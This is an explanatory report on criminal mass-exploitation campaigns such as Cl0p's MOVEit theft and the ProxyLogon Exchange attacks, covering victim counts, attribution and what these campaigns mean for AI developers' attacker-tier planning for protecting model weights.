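# Criminal mass-exploitation campaigns and the attacker tiers AI developers prepare for

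## What mass exploitation is and why wide reach was taken as a sign of a state

Mass exploitation means using one exploit, a working method of breaking into a piece of software, against every reachable system that runs that software. The attackers choose a product rather than particular organisations, look for computers on the internet that run it, and break into as many as they can before the owners install a fix. In 2021 hackers whom the US government ties to China's Ministry of State Security used the ProxyLogon flaws to break into Microsoft's Exchange email servers, and criminals used the same flaws that year. In 2023 the extortion group Cl0p attacked MOVEit, a product for transferring files. In both cases criminals achieved a reach that people in the field had come to associate with governments.

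Mass exploitation is a particular concern for companies that develop advanced AI models because they have to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. Plans for protecting weights often specify an attacker tier, a graded category of attacker that the plan should stop. For example, the research organisation RAND grades attack operations in five categories, from amateur attempts to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A criminal group that breaks into everyone who runs a product is hard to place in such a scheme, because it may break into a developer it never singled out. Some people conclude that untargeted campaigns expose AI developers whatever tier they have prepared for. Whether they are right depends on how likely a break-in is and what the attackers could then reach.

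### The life of one flaw

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sets out much of the basic vocabulary. A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use. It may be a mistake in the code, an intended feature that someone can misuse, or a user's error, such as a default password that nobody changed. One example is a coding mistake in SMB, the part of Windows that shares files across a network. An exploit is the code or technique that uses the weakness to gain access, and the exploit for the SMB mistake is called EternalBlue. The US National Security Agency originally found the flaw, as eWeek reported, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit. A patch is the vendor's correction, and Microsoft released one for this flaw on 14 March 2017.

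A flaw that attackers can use is a zero-day until a patch exists. Before 14 March, anyone who held EternalBlue could break into Windows machines, and their owners had no fix to install. After that date the same flaw was an n-day, meaning that it was publicly known and patched but still open on machines that nobody had updated. WannaCry, which was ransomware (software that locks a victim's files and demands payment), struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch, so the flaw it used was by then an n-day. Definitions of a zero-day differ slightly. The NCSC uses the term for flaws that the vendor does not yet know about, while *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, counts any flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was public. Google's test is easier to apply because patch dates are public, while there is often no public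 record of when a vendor first learned of a flaw.

An internet-facing system accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, as a company's mail server generally must to receive mail. A web shell is a small program that an attacker leaves on a breached web server so they can send the server commands later. *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, gives an example of both. Attackers reached Exchange mail servers from outside, used further flaws to raise their privileges, and installed web shells. These kept working after the owners had patched, because a patch blocks new break-ins through a flaw but doesn't remove attackers who are already inside. GAO also reports that the White House judged with high confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security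 conducted operations through these Exchange flaws.

### How attackers choose victims

In a targeted attack, the attacker singles out a victim because they are interested in its business or have been paid to attack it. The NCSC warns that the groundwork can take months and that these attacks often do more damage because they are tailored to the victim's systems and people. In an un-targeted attack, attackers go after as many devices, services or users as possible and "do not care about who the victim is".

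The NCSC names only two kinds of attack, but its un-targeted class covers two different patterns. An opportunistic attacker goes after easy victims through any available weakness, such as a guessable password or a neglected server. An untargeted campaign, in the narrower sense, attacks whoever runs a particular product. The distinction matters for defence. Good housekeeping works well against opportunists, who can move on to someone easier. It does much less against an untargeted campaign that uses a zero-day, because careful and careless customers run the same flawed software and have no patch to install. The distinction mostly disappears when the campaign uses an n-day, because the people still running the flawed version are the ones who did not update.

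A harder case is an attacker who breaks in widely and then chooses which victims to pursue. This is roughly what happened to customers of SolarWinds, a Texas company whose Orion product manages computer networks. According to GAO, attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service began putting malicious code into a file in February 2020. SolarWinds unknowingly shipped that file in ordinary Orion updates, which customers could download from late March to early June. The code lay dormant on a customer's system for about two weeks, then gathered information about its surroundings and, at some customers, connected to the attackers' servers. The attackers reviewed the information they received and decided whether to go further. In most cases they did not, and the customers they pursued had high intelligence value, including several federal agencies.

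Officials and SolarWinds described the attack in opposite terms. Anne Neuberger, then deputy national security adviser, called it "broad and indiscriminate" at the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021). SolarWinds, in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, thought its evidence fitted an attack that was "highly targeted". The first description suits the distribution stage, when the attackers sent their code to whoever used the product, and the second suits the later stage, when they chose which of those organizations to spy on. It therefore makes more sense to label the stages than the campaign. Being obscure or uninteresting did not protect an organization from receiving the malicious update, but it probably did keep the attackers from coming back to use it.

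NotPetya, a destructive program that spread in June 2017, complicates the definitions in another way. It entered through an update to MeDoc, tax accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, a case summary from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn. The attackers hit whoever ran the product, which makes the campaign untargeted, but choosing a Ukrainian tax product was a way of choosing Ukraine. The program then spread through internal networks, including the worldwide networks of multinationals with offices in Ukraine. The definition holds only with the caution that a product's customers are already a selected group, so an attacker who chooses the product carefully has already done some targeting.

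SolarWinds, NotPetya and WannaCry are grouped here because of their reach, though SolarWinds was not mass exploitation in the strict sense. Its customers received a poisoned update from a supplier they trusted, so the attackers didn't need to exploit the customers' copies of Orion to get their code in. NotPetya also began with a poisoned update and used exploits only to spread. WannaCry is the clearest example of mass exploitation among the three.

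### Reach and depth

Reach is how many organisations a campaign breaks into. Depth is how far the attackers get inside one organisation, measured by the defences they must pass, such as a second login or a barrier between two parts of the network.

The reach and depth of the SolarWinds attackers' access varied widely over time. For at least nine months before their test run in October 2019, they had deep access to one organisation, SolarWinds itself, including its email and software development environment. The updates of spring 2020 then carried their code to thousands of customers, but they made no use of it at most of them. They gained deep access again at the hundred or so organisations they did pursue. Neuberger said the attackers' techniques led the government to believe that any files or emails on a compromised network were likely compromised.

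The damage an attack does is a poor guide to how deeply the attacker can get into a well-guarded network. WannaCry spread from machine to machine by the same exploit, EternalBlue, so it needed only more unpatched machines. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) reports that it still led NHS England to declare a major incident. NotPetya also carried EternalBlue, along with other ways of spreading. At Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals, it cut staff off from critical systems, such as those for cardiology, radiology and surgery, for about a week, and from administrative systems for almost a month, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*. Programs like these damage whatever machines they reach. Finding and stealing one valuable file from a well-guarded server is a different task, and wide reach gives an attacker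 no special help with it beyond the first foothold.

### Why the victim counts disagree

A campaign's reach can be counted in several units. The smallest is the server or computer, but one organisation may own a single breached machine or thousands, so a count of machines is a poor guide to the number of organisations. Another count covers the organisations that the attackers broke into directly. A wider one adds organisations hit through a vendor, which mattered a great deal in the MOVEit campaign. A company that never ran the product could still lose data if its payroll provider ran it. The largest number is usually that of people whose data the attackers took, and it can have official consequences. GAO notes that US federal agencies must declare a major incident when someone gains unauthorised access to the personal data of 100,000 people or more.

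The table gives counts from various sources for the three comparison cases. The US government blamed North Korea for WannaCry in December 2017, according to a Reuters report in Fortune, *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017). The American victim count comes from an editorial published the same day and cited in CyberScoop's *White House blames North Korea for WannaCry ransomware outbreak*. For NotPetya, US prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, in October 2020, but no court had tested those accusations when the Justice Department announced them. The figure for Ukraine comes from first-day observations in Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017).

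| Campaign | Whom the US government blames | Unit | Count | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | Computers | More than 200,000, in at least 100 countries | National Audit Office |
| WannaCry, May 2017 | North Korea | Computers | More than 300,000, in 150 countries | US official, via CyberScoop |
| NotPetya, June 2017 | GRU officers, Russia | Computers in Ukraine | More than 12,500, plus infections in 64 other countries | Microsoft |
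| SolarWinds, 2020 | Foreign Intelligence Service, Russia | Customers who downloaded the update | Up to 18,000 | SolarWinds |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Foreign Intelligence Service, Russia | Organisations compromised | 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies | White House |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Foreign Intelligence Service, Russia | Customers hacked through the update | Fewer than 100 | SolarWinds |

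The two WannaCry figures use the same unit but differ by half. Nobody keeps a register of infected computers, so every total is an estimate based on the infections the counter could see. The estimates for NotPetya differ far more. TechSpot reported around 300,000 infected computers in the first 24 hours, but Microsoft's telemetry later showed fewer than 20,000, more than 70% of them in Ukraine, according to Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak*. The telemetry is more trustworthy because it comes from the machines themselves, although it covers only machines that report to Microsoft. Financial losses are a poor substitute for a count of infected computers because a few very large victims can dominate the total. The Justice Department attributed nearly $1 billion in losses to three NotPetya victims alone, and CyberScoop reported worldwide estimates as high as $10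 billion.

The SolarWinds figures fall for a better reason, which is that they count different things. Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* reported that the company notified about 33,000 Orion customers and thought that fewer than 18,000 might have used the version with the malicious code. Some of those never installed what they had downloaded, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the code could not contact the attackers. Of the rest, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 had servers in contact with the attackers, based on a sample of DNS data, the records of which internet addresses computers look up. On the White House figures, about 165 customers downloaded the update for every organisation that the attackers compromised.

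SolarWinds had an obvious interest in a low number, and its estimate is slightly below the government's. The difference could also be innocent, because the company counted only customers hacked through the malicious update, and GAO records that the attackers used other techniques too. Early press reports, as SecurityWeek recalls, put the number of breached organisations at more than 250, but that figure turned out to be wrong.

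### Why thousands of victims suggested a government

The association with states came partly from the price of zero-days. In 2016 the NCSC wrote that they were selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds, and it linked their use to more capable and better-resourced attackers. Owners also had reason to use them sparingly, because once defenders discover a new technique, cheap reusable versions follow, sometimes within days. Charrier and colleagues likewise recall a time when only the best-resourced groups had zero-days and guarded them closely. Criminals were seen as less capable. Fairfield, a British official cited by Computer Weekly, described the criminal threat as persistent, lower-level and chronic, and said that states have the most sophisticated capabilities but still use the simplest tool that will do the job.

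Three famous incidents, WannaCry, NotPetya and SolarWinds, spread across the world within a four-year period. The US government attributed each to a state, so it was natural to take very wide reach as a sign that a state was responsible.

Wide reach was weaker evidence of a state attacker than it seemed, even at the time. WannaCry and NotPetya both used flaws that Microsoft had already patched, and the Shadow Brokers had published the exploits, so much of the hard work behind EternalBlue was done before North Korea or the GRU used it. Amyas Morse, who headed the National Audit Office, called WannaCry "a relatively unsophisticated attack" that basic security practice could have prevented. The attackers may not even have wanted it to spread so far. Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, cited it as a case of attackers losing control, according to Computer Weekly's *Uncontrolled cyber attacks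 on UK cyber defenders’ radar*. A competent criminal group with the same leaked exploit could plausibly have done as much. SolarWinds did take a state's patience, but that patience went into getting deep inside one software company, and the thousands of recipients were that company's existing customers.

Zero-days have also become a less reliable sign of a state. Charrier and colleagues tracked 90 that attackers exploited in 2025 and tied nine to confirmed or likely financially motivated groups, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. According to Computer Weekly, Google could attribute 42 of the 90, including 15 to commercial spyware vendors and 12 to states, so the criminal groups' nine make up about a fifth of the attributed total. A zero-day still points more often to a state or a spyware vendor than to a criminal, but it doesn't prove that either was responsible. The true criminal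 share could well be lower than a fifth, because extortionists, unlike spies, have to announce themselves to get paid.

Criminals also use zero-days against large numbers of victims, not just a handful of rich ones. By 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, attackers were exploiting Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their operations. Someone using the Cl0p name then sent extortion emails to executives at hundreds of organisations, a figure reported by The Record. Charrier and colleagues associate that name mainly with a group they call FIN11, and saw FIN11 or related clusters exploit zero-days in 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

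## Cl0p's MOVEit campaign of 2023

The largest campaign under the Cl0p name came two years before the Oracle emails. Over a few days in late May 2023, the group copied files from hundreds of servers running MOVEit Transfer. Analysts who tracked the disclosures counted more than 2,700 affected organisations. Most of these organisations had given their data to someone who ran MOVEit and did not run it themselves.

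Cl0p first appeared in February 2019 as a strain of ransomware, and people now use the name for both the software and the criminals behind it. Security companies have their own labels for those criminals. *#StopRansomware* (2023), a joint advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, treats TA505 as another name for Cl0p, while Google mostly connects Cl0p with FIN11. The labels overlap, but nobody has shown that they cover exactly the same people.

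### What a file transfer server holds

Managed file transfer software moves files between organisations and records who sent what to whom. An employer might use it every month to send staff records to a payroll company, which returns the payslips the same way. Such files are often too large or too sensitive for email, and auditors like having a record of the transfers. Because the other party is outside the organisation, the server generally has to be reachable from the internet. Files stay on the server until the other party collects them, and sometimes long afterwards if nobody deletes them.

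A payroll company may receive all the files from its several hundred clients on one server. Anyone who breaks into that server gets staff records from every client without entering any client's own network.

MOVEit Transfer, a product of Progress Software, was a popular choice for this work. Thousands of governments, financial institutions and other bodies use it, according to *Unpacking the MOVEit Breach*, a running analysis by the antivirus company Emsisoft. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, attributes part of its popularity to the fact that it met the compliance rules of several government agencies and highly regulated industries, so organisations with sensitive data tended to pick it. Banks, insurers and healthcare firms therefore came to depend on the same code, which made a mistake in it unusually valuable to a thief. According to *A Chill in the Air* by Censys, a company that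 scans the internet for exposed systems, over 2,000 MOVEit instances were online during the campaign.

### From the first tests to the theft

The mistake was an SQL injection flaw, catalogued as CVE-2023-34362. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A web application with this kind of flaw inserts a visitor's text into a query without separating it from the query's instructions, so an attacker can send text that the database will run as a command. An attacker could exploit the MOVEit flaw without a username or password.

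The group, or someone close to it, seems to have had a working exploit for almost two years before the 2023 campaign. Kroll, a consultancy that investigates breaches, presents the evidence in *Clop Ransomware Likely Sitting on MOVEit Transfer Vulnerability (CVE-2023-34362) Since 2021* (2023). It searched its clients' old server logs and found activity matching the exploit between 6 and 18 July 2021. The intruder retrieved the "Org ID", a number that identifies the organisation using the server. The commands were far enough apart that Kroll suspected someone was entering them by hand. On 27 April 2022, similar commands reached several organisations over about two hours, including two within 24 seconds of each other, so the group had probably automated the process by then.

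The same activity returned on a much larger scale on 15 and 16 May 2023, for about twenty hours, and again briefly on 22 May. Kroll thinks the group was identifying which organisations it could get into, so that it could sort its victims and keep track of their data. The attackers had a partial list of names before they stole anything, which slightly complicates the description of the campaign as untargeted, but they don't appear to have used the list to narrow their choice of victims. The eventual victims included universities, law firms, energy companies and banks, which had little in common except the software.

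The mass theft began on 27 May, the Saturday of the US Memorial Day weekend. According to the security company Anvilogic, a Cl0p representative confirmed to the news site BleepingComputer that the attacks began on that date and that the group had chosen the holiday deliberately. An automated attack used the flaw to install a web shell on each server. The web shell, which investigators named LEMURLOOT, was written specifically for MOVEit and given a file name close to that of a genuine part of the product.

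According to CISA, LEMURLOOT required a password from its operators, who could then use it to list the contents of MOVEit's database, download files and read the settings for any Microsoft Azure cloud storage connected to MOVEit. They could also create an administrator account with a name that sounded like a routine maintenance service. That account was stored in the database, so a victim who rebuilt the web server but kept the old database would have left the attackers a way back in.

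Progress warned its customers and released a patch on 31 May, according to TechTarget's *Clop MoveIt Transfer attacks affect over 2,000 organizations*. By then the attackers had been exploiting the flaw for four days. The patch fixed the flaw but could not undo the theft of files they had already taken.

On 5 June Cl0p claimed responsibility, and Microsoft attributed the attacks to the same group, according to Cisco's threat research arm, Talos. After an earlier campaign against the GoAnywhere product, the group had spent several weeks sorting through stolen files and sent ransom notes to senior executives at the affected companies. This time it posted a notice on its website telling MOVEit users to write in, probably because it had more victims than it could easily contact individually. According to Kroll, the group offered to prove what it had taken and discuss a price, and threatened to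 publish the name of any company that didn't make contact.

Cl0p carried out the threat in batches. An early list had more than 60 names, including Siemens Energy, Schneider Electric, Sony, UCLA and the accountancy firms EY and PwC. SecurityWeek reported that the group had already leaked data it said came from the oil company Shell. By 28 July the list had passed 250 organisations, according to *Clop Leaks* (Kim-McLeod, 2023), written for the security company ReliaQuest.

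### Extortion without encryption

Cl0p started as a ransomware group, but in the MOVEit campaign it stole data without encrypting victims' files. According to Trend Micro's *Ransomware Spotlight*, the group first attempted "double extortion" against a pharmaceutical company in April 2020, which means encrypting a victim's data and also threatening to publish a stolen copy. CISA found that the group relied mostly on theft from 2021 on.

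Theft suits mass exploitation much better than encryption does. To halt a company by encrypting its data, an attacker usually has to spread from the first breached machine to the many others the company depends on, which takes skilled work in every network. A file transfer server already holds the valuable files, so an attacker who wants to steal them can run the same script against every victim and leave. Backups, the standard protection against ransomware, don't prevent the attacker from publishing stolen files.

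This kind of extortion also has drawbacks for the attackers. Victims whose systems still work are under less pressure to pay, and payment buys them only a promise that the thieves will delete their copy of the data. The stolen files may also be of little use for extortion. The thieves know little about the files when they take them, which is presumably why CISA describes weeks of sorting through stolen data after the GoAnywhere campaign.

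This way of working also explains why the campaign had so little depth. In most cases, the attackers only had to get past the flawed web application to reach everything they wanted. They could have tried to go further, since LEMURLOOT let them issue commands to a server inside each victim's systems, and Cisco Talos warned that the flaw could let an intruder disable antivirus software or install other malware. The public record mostly covers theft from MOVEit itself. CISA's advisory doesn't mention deeper intrusions, but it was published only eleven days after the mass theft began, so it is weaker evidence that there were none than the fact that the group's business model didn't require them.

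### Who the 2,700 victims were

There is no official total of victims. Emsisoft built its tally from breach notices to US states, company filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, other public disclosures and Cl0p's own website. Cybersecurity Dive analysed that data together with similar data from KonBriefing Research, and counted more than 2,700 affected organisations and 93.3 million affected people as of 1 January 2024.

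The counts took seven months to reach those numbers, even though the mass theft largely happened within days. SecurityWeek's *Nearly 1,000 Organizations, 60 Million Individuals Impacted by MOVEit Hack* reported that Emsisoft knew of 988 affected organisations and roughly 59 million people on 24 August 2023. At about that time, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the number of organisations had risen by nearly 40% in one week. A later Emsisoft tally, reported by TechTarget, had 2,095 organisations and 62 million people. Between the two Emsisoft tallies, the number of organisations more than doubled while the number of people rose by only about 5%. The number of people then rose by another half by January. Many of the late additions were small, but a few were enormous. An estimate of the campaign's reach made in its first month would have been wrong by a factor of ten or more.

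The slow growth came largely from vendors. Cybersecurity Dive found that 84% of the known victims lost data through a third party. The attackers directly hit Zellis, a British payroll company that ran MOVEit. The BBC and British Airways became victims because they used Zellis, an expert told SecurityWeek. PBI, which does research for pension and financial companies, had a similar role in the pension business. SecurityWeek reported that it held data belonging to several organisations and millions of people. Cybersecurity Dive also listed education service providers among the victims, and a breach at one of those can affect all the schools it works for. Affected organisations could be more than one step removed from the breached vendor. For example, a pension fund might learn from its research contractor that the fund had lost data, and then have to tell the employers whose staff it covered.

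If 84% of about 2,700 organisations were indirect victims, the remaining 16% comes to roughly 430 direct ones, and each known direct victim accounted for about five others on average. That estimate fits Emsisoft's statement that the thieves took data from "hundreds" of MOVEit deployments, and the 250 or so names on Cl0p's list by late July. The figure of 430 is a minimum, because a company that paid quickly or had no legal duty to disclose may never have appeared in any public record.

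The 430 direct victims would equal about a fifth of the 2,000 or more servers that Censys could see. The comparison is rough because one organisation may run several servers. EY, for instance, told SecurityWeek that the vast majority of its systems using the transfer service were not compromised. Still, it suggests that some organisations running MOVEit had no known breach, even though the attackers had prepared for two years and their zero-day required no login. Some owners may have been lucky, some may have limited who could connect, and Cl0p may have run out of time before the patch.

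The figure of 93.3 million people has errors in both directions. It adds up separate disclosures, so it may count someone twice if their bank and pension fund both lost data. It also leaves out people affected at the many organisations that never published a number, and it covers the United States more completely than other countries because breach notices to states are an American requirement.

CISA's MOVEit advisory of 7 June 2023 includes an estimate that TA505 has compromised more than 3,000 organisations in the United States and 8,000 worldwide. The estimate covers the group's whole history and appears in a passage about its record as one of the world's largest distributors of phishing and malicious spam. Most of those compromises came from such emails and required no zero-day. The figures are easily mistaken for a count of MOVEit victims, but CISA could not have been counting them,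 because almost none had come forward by then.

### Before and after MOVEit

The MOVEit campaign was the third time Cl0p had used zero-days against a file transfer product. In 2020 and 2021 the group attacked Accellion's ageing File Transfer Appliance. According to Narang's *MOVEit linked to Clop ransomware gang*, it used four flaws and installed a web shell written for that product. Up to 100 companies lost data, and the attackers deployed no ransomware.

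In late January 2023, Cl0p attacked GoAnywhere, a file transfer product from Fortra, and claimed to have hit about 130 victims over ten days. That number seems fairly accurate, since Kroll later counted over 100 victims whose stolen data had been posted on Cl0p's site. CISA reported no sign that the attackers had moved from GoAnywhere into the rest of any victim's network, and took this to suggest that the breach was limited to the platform.

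One exception came in November 2021, when researchers caught Cl0p operators using a flaw in Serv-U, a SolarWinds file transfer product, to get into corporate networks and install ransomware, according to Trend Micro. The shallow break-ins at GoAnywhere customers were therefore probably a choice, since people working under the Cl0p name had shown that they could get from a file transfer server into the network behind it.

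Cl0p kept targeting file-transfer software after MOVEit. In December 2024 it claimed a wave of thefts from users of Harmony, VLTrader and LexiCom, three products made by Cleo, but said it couldn't give an exact number of victims. The attackers used two flaws, one of which Cleo had disclosed in October. Observers had at first blamed Termite, a newer ransomware group.

The Oracle campaign of 2025 went beyond file transfer software. The extortion emails started on 29 September, seven weeks after the first known exploitation on 9 August. Oracle initially told customers that the attacks had affected those who had not installed its July patches. On 4 October it published an emergency patch for a new flaw, according to Arete's *Oracle Vulnerability Exploited by Cl0p*. For a few days, customers who had installed the July patches had reason to believe, wrongly, that they were safe. Google's analysts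 believed that dozens of organisations had lost data and noted that other groups might have been involved.

In 2026 attackers targeted Windchill, which manufacturers use to store product designs, and its add-on FlexPLM. SecurityWeek reported that the vendor, PTC, disclosed the flaw on 17 June and warned of attacks the next day. Ransom-ISAC, a group that shares information about ransomware, thought attackers had probably been using it as a zero-day since early June. Hive Pro's *Cl0p-Linked Actors Exploit PTC Windchill and FlexPLM in Data Theft Campaign* notes that no published trace of the attackers predates 18 June, so an earlier start is likely but unproven. The French news site LeMagIT, in *Cl0p revient avec une nouvelle campagne d'exploitation de vulnérabilité*, reports that extortion emails went out from 20 July to hundreds of employees at each affected organisation.

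Hive Pro also cautioned that emails signed "Cl0p" establish only that someone was using the brand. That was fair in July, but later evidence makes a simple impostor unlikely. Censys found the contact addresses from the emails on Cl0p's leak site, and victims' full names began appearing there on 12 August. SecurityWeek's *Cl0p Ransomware Group Names Over 40 Victims of PTC Windchill Campaign* (2026) reports more than 40 named victims, and CPO Magazine's *Clop Ransomware Gang Breaches 50+ Organizations, Including GE, Philips, and Shell* reports more than 50. These are the group's own claims. Shell, Philips, Fiserv and GE said they were investigating, and none had confirmed a significant breach.

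Windchill offered far fewer targets than MOVEit, with fewer than 100 instances visible to Censys. If the list of 40 to 50 names is roughly accurate, the group may have reached about half of the customers it could see, a far larger share than in 2023. Even an uncommon product can be worth attacking this way if its users are defence contractors and electronics manufacturers.

The table compares the campaigns. The second column gives dwell time, the time the attackers were active before the vendor or the victims knew.

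| Campaign | Dwell time | Victims | Technical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2020–21 | Unclear | Up to 100 companies | Four zero-days and a web shell written for the product |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | Ten days of theft, by the group's account | About 130 claimed | One zero-day |
| MOVEit, 2023 | Four days of mass theft, after tests over 22 months | Over 2,700 organisations, of which roughly 430 direct | One zero-day, an automated attack and a web shell written for the product |
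| Cleo, 2024 | Unclear | Unknown, even to the group | Two flaws, one already disclosed |
| Oracle E-Business Suite, 2025 | 51 days to the first emails, 56 to the patch | Dozens, by Google's estimate | A zero-day that needed no login |
| Windchill, 2026 | About two weeks, if the early June date is right | 40 to 50 or more claimed | A critical flaw chained with a lesser one, and an implant written for the product |

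The MOVEit campaign stands out for its number of victims, but not for its technical difficulty. The Accellion attack used more flaws and reached far fewer organisations. MOVEit affected so many because many of its customers held data for hundreds of other organisations. The Oracle attackers stayed undetected for far longer, but estimates suggest that this did not bring them more victims.

The latest implant suggests that Cl0p may be starting to go deeper into victims' networks. SecurityWeek reports that ReliaQuest found the implant can decrypt every credential stored in Windchill's keystore and run further code inside the application, which would help an intruder move to other systems. There is no public account yet of Cl0p using stolen Windchill credentials to do this.

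### How much of this looked like a state

Cl0p's decision to hold the exploit back is the part of the MOVEit campaign that most resembles the work of an intelligence service. An unused zero-day can lose its value at any time if the vendor fixes the flaw by accident or someone else finds it. Cl0p apparently took that risk from July 2021 to May 2023. Kroll believes that the exploit was finished by the time of the GoAnywhere attack and that the group chose to run the two campaigns one after the other. Doing so would take an organisation with more than one exploit and the discipline not to use them all at once.

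There are more ordinary explanations for the delay, however. Anvilogic thinks the group was waiting until it had the tools for the final attack, which fits its move from manual commands in 2021 to automated ones in 2022. The group may also have lacked the staff to work on MOVEit at the same time as GoAnywhere, if it needed weeks to sort the files of 130 GoAnywhere victims. Neither explanation requires the strategic patience of a government, though the result for defenders is the same.

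The choice of a holiday weekend is poor evidence that a state was behind the campaign. Kroll compares the timing with that of the attack on the software company Kaseya, which began on 2 July 2021, at the start of another holiday weekend. A criminal ransomware group carried out that attack too. A weekend when security staff are away helps extortionists who plan to steal everything in a few days much more than it helps a spy who hopes to stay for a year.

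Finding the flaw took skill, but perhaps not rare skill. It was an SQL injection flaw, one of the oldest and best understood kinds of mistake in web software. Within months of the campaign drawing attention to MOVEit, people found five more vulnerabilities in the service, according to Cybersecurity Dive. These discoveries suggest that MOVEit had received little expert scrutiny before the campaign, and that a patient criminal team could have found the first flaw without a government's resources. They don't prove that it was easy to find, because flaws are always easier to find when many people are looking.

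The rest of the operation was unlike espionage. The group took files in bulk without knowing what most of them contained, used up a valuable exploit in four days, and then announced itself on a public website. The SolarWinds attackers left most of their potential victims alone, which reduced the risk of discovery. Cl0p didn't need lasting secrecy because it planned to tell its victims about the theft, so its exploit only had to work until the group had collected enough data to extort them.

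### Whether the group found the flaws itself

If Cl0p's own researchers find the exploits it uses, few other criminals may be able to do what it did, but if it buys them, anyone with enough money could run a similar campaign.

Three kinds of evidence support the view that Cl0p finds its own vulnerabilities. First, Kroll has high confidence, based on logs, that the MOVEit exploit was in use in July 2021, and saw it develop from slow manual commands to a fast automated tool, as it probably would if a team were working on its own discovery. Second, The Hacker News' *Cl0p Affiliates Target Internet-Exposed PTC Windchill and FlexPLM with Unauthenticated RCE* (2026) lists seven enterprise products that the group has exploited since Accellion, most of them for file transfer. A group that depended on buying exploits would probably have a more mixed collection. Third, the web shells show close knowledge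 of the products. LEMURLOOT's developers understood how MOVEit stores its files and accounts, and someone who knows a product that well is in a good position to find its flaws.

None of this shows that Cl0p discovered the vulnerability itself, because a group that had bought the exploit in mid-2021 would have left much the same traces. It would still have needed to test the exploit by hand, automate it and write a web shell. The preference for file transfer products could equally reflect a standing request to a supplier for such exploits. Cl0p is used to paying for help. CISA describes TA505 as both a customer of initial access brokers, who sell entry to networks they have already broken into, and a broker itself. A successful extortion group could also afford a zero-day at the prices the NCSC reported.

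The link between the 2021 tests and Cl0p is also less firm than it looks, because it depends on internet addresses. The tests of April 2022 and 15–16 May 2023 came from the same block of addresses as the GoAnywhere attack, but from different addresses within it, and the brief test on 22 May came from outside that block. The July 2021 address is better evidence because investigators had tied that exact address to Cl0p's attempts on Serv-U in the same month. However, criminals rent their servers, and the servers change hands. Censys examined the machines in the Windchill campaign and saw services appear and vanish within a day, along with signs that some machines had passed to new operators. An address match within one month is therefore fairly persuasive, but a similar address a year later is only suggestive.

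Several groups may also be working under one name. Trend Micro attributes the Accellion attacks to two groups with known connections to FIN11, and analysts have described the people behind the Windchill break-ins as a Cl0p affiliate. Different people could have found a flaw, broken in and run the leak site, and they could have been paid separately.

Someone working with Cl0p probably had the MOVEit exploit by July 2021 and quite possibly found the flaw themselves, though the evidence that they found it is much weaker than the evidence that they had the exploit. Another gang may now have better evidence. In September 2026 the extortion group ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's leak site, defaced it and demanded payment and a public apology, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026). ShinyHunters claims to have taken source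 code and internal logs.

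## Criminal use of the ProxyLogon flaws in 2021

The criminals who broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers in March 2021 used flaws that others had already found. A Chinese state group had been exploiting them for two months, and the patch Microsoft released on 2 March gave skilled readers a good idea of where they were. Less than three days later, a gang that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers was attacking Exchange servers. Ransomware followed within two weeks, though it did little damage at first.

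### What the four flaws allowed together

Exchange handles an organisation's email, calendars and contacts. The flaws were in the version that organisations run on their own servers. Microsoft (2021) said they did not affect Exchange Online, which it hosts. The company patched even the 2010 edition, which it no longer supported, and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021) inferred that the faulty code was more than ten years old.

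The most important flaw, CVE-2021-26855, let an outsider get past the login without a password by sending web requests that Exchange accepted as if they came from the server itself. DEVCORE, the Taiwanese consultancy that found the flaw, called it ProxyLogon, and people now use that name for all four flaws.

CVE-2021-26855 let attackers get past the login on an Exchange server. They could then write a web shell using CVE-2021-26858 or CVE-2021-27065, which both allowed a logged-in user to write a file anywhere on the server. CVE-2021-26857, in the part of Exchange that handles voicemail, let attackers run code with the highest privileges on the machine if they had an administrator's permission or another flaw to combine it with. According to the antivirus company ESET (2021), the flaws together let an attacker take over any Exchange server they could reach.

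An attacker who breaks into an Exchange server can also use it to reach the rest of the network. In a later review of the attacks, Microsoft noted that many organisations ran backup software on these servers with domain administrator rights, which give control over an organisation's Windows computers. An attacker who copied the passwords stored on the server might get those rights without breaking into a second machine, and could then try to copy every password in the organisation's central directory. Cl0p mostly stopped at the MOVEit servers it broke into, which held the valuable files, but a criminal on a carelessly configured Exchange server could get much further into the network.

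### From DEVCORE's report to the mass break-ins

DEVCORE began studying Exchange in October 2020. According to Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, DEVCORE found ProxyLogon on 10 December, showed on 27 December that it gave an outsider administrator rights, and found one of the file-writing flaws three days later. DEVCORE reported both flaws to Microsoft on 5 January 2021. The researcher who found them, known as Orange Tsai, wrote on Twitter that day about a very serious flaw, without naming the product, and hoped that nobody else had found it.

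Volexity, an American security firm, later traced attacks using the flaws back to 3 January 2021. ESET suggested that either two teams had found the flaws independently or the attackers had somehow obtained information about them. US prosecutors date the first break-ins to "late 2020". If any took place before 10 December, a leak of DEVCORE's work can't explain them.

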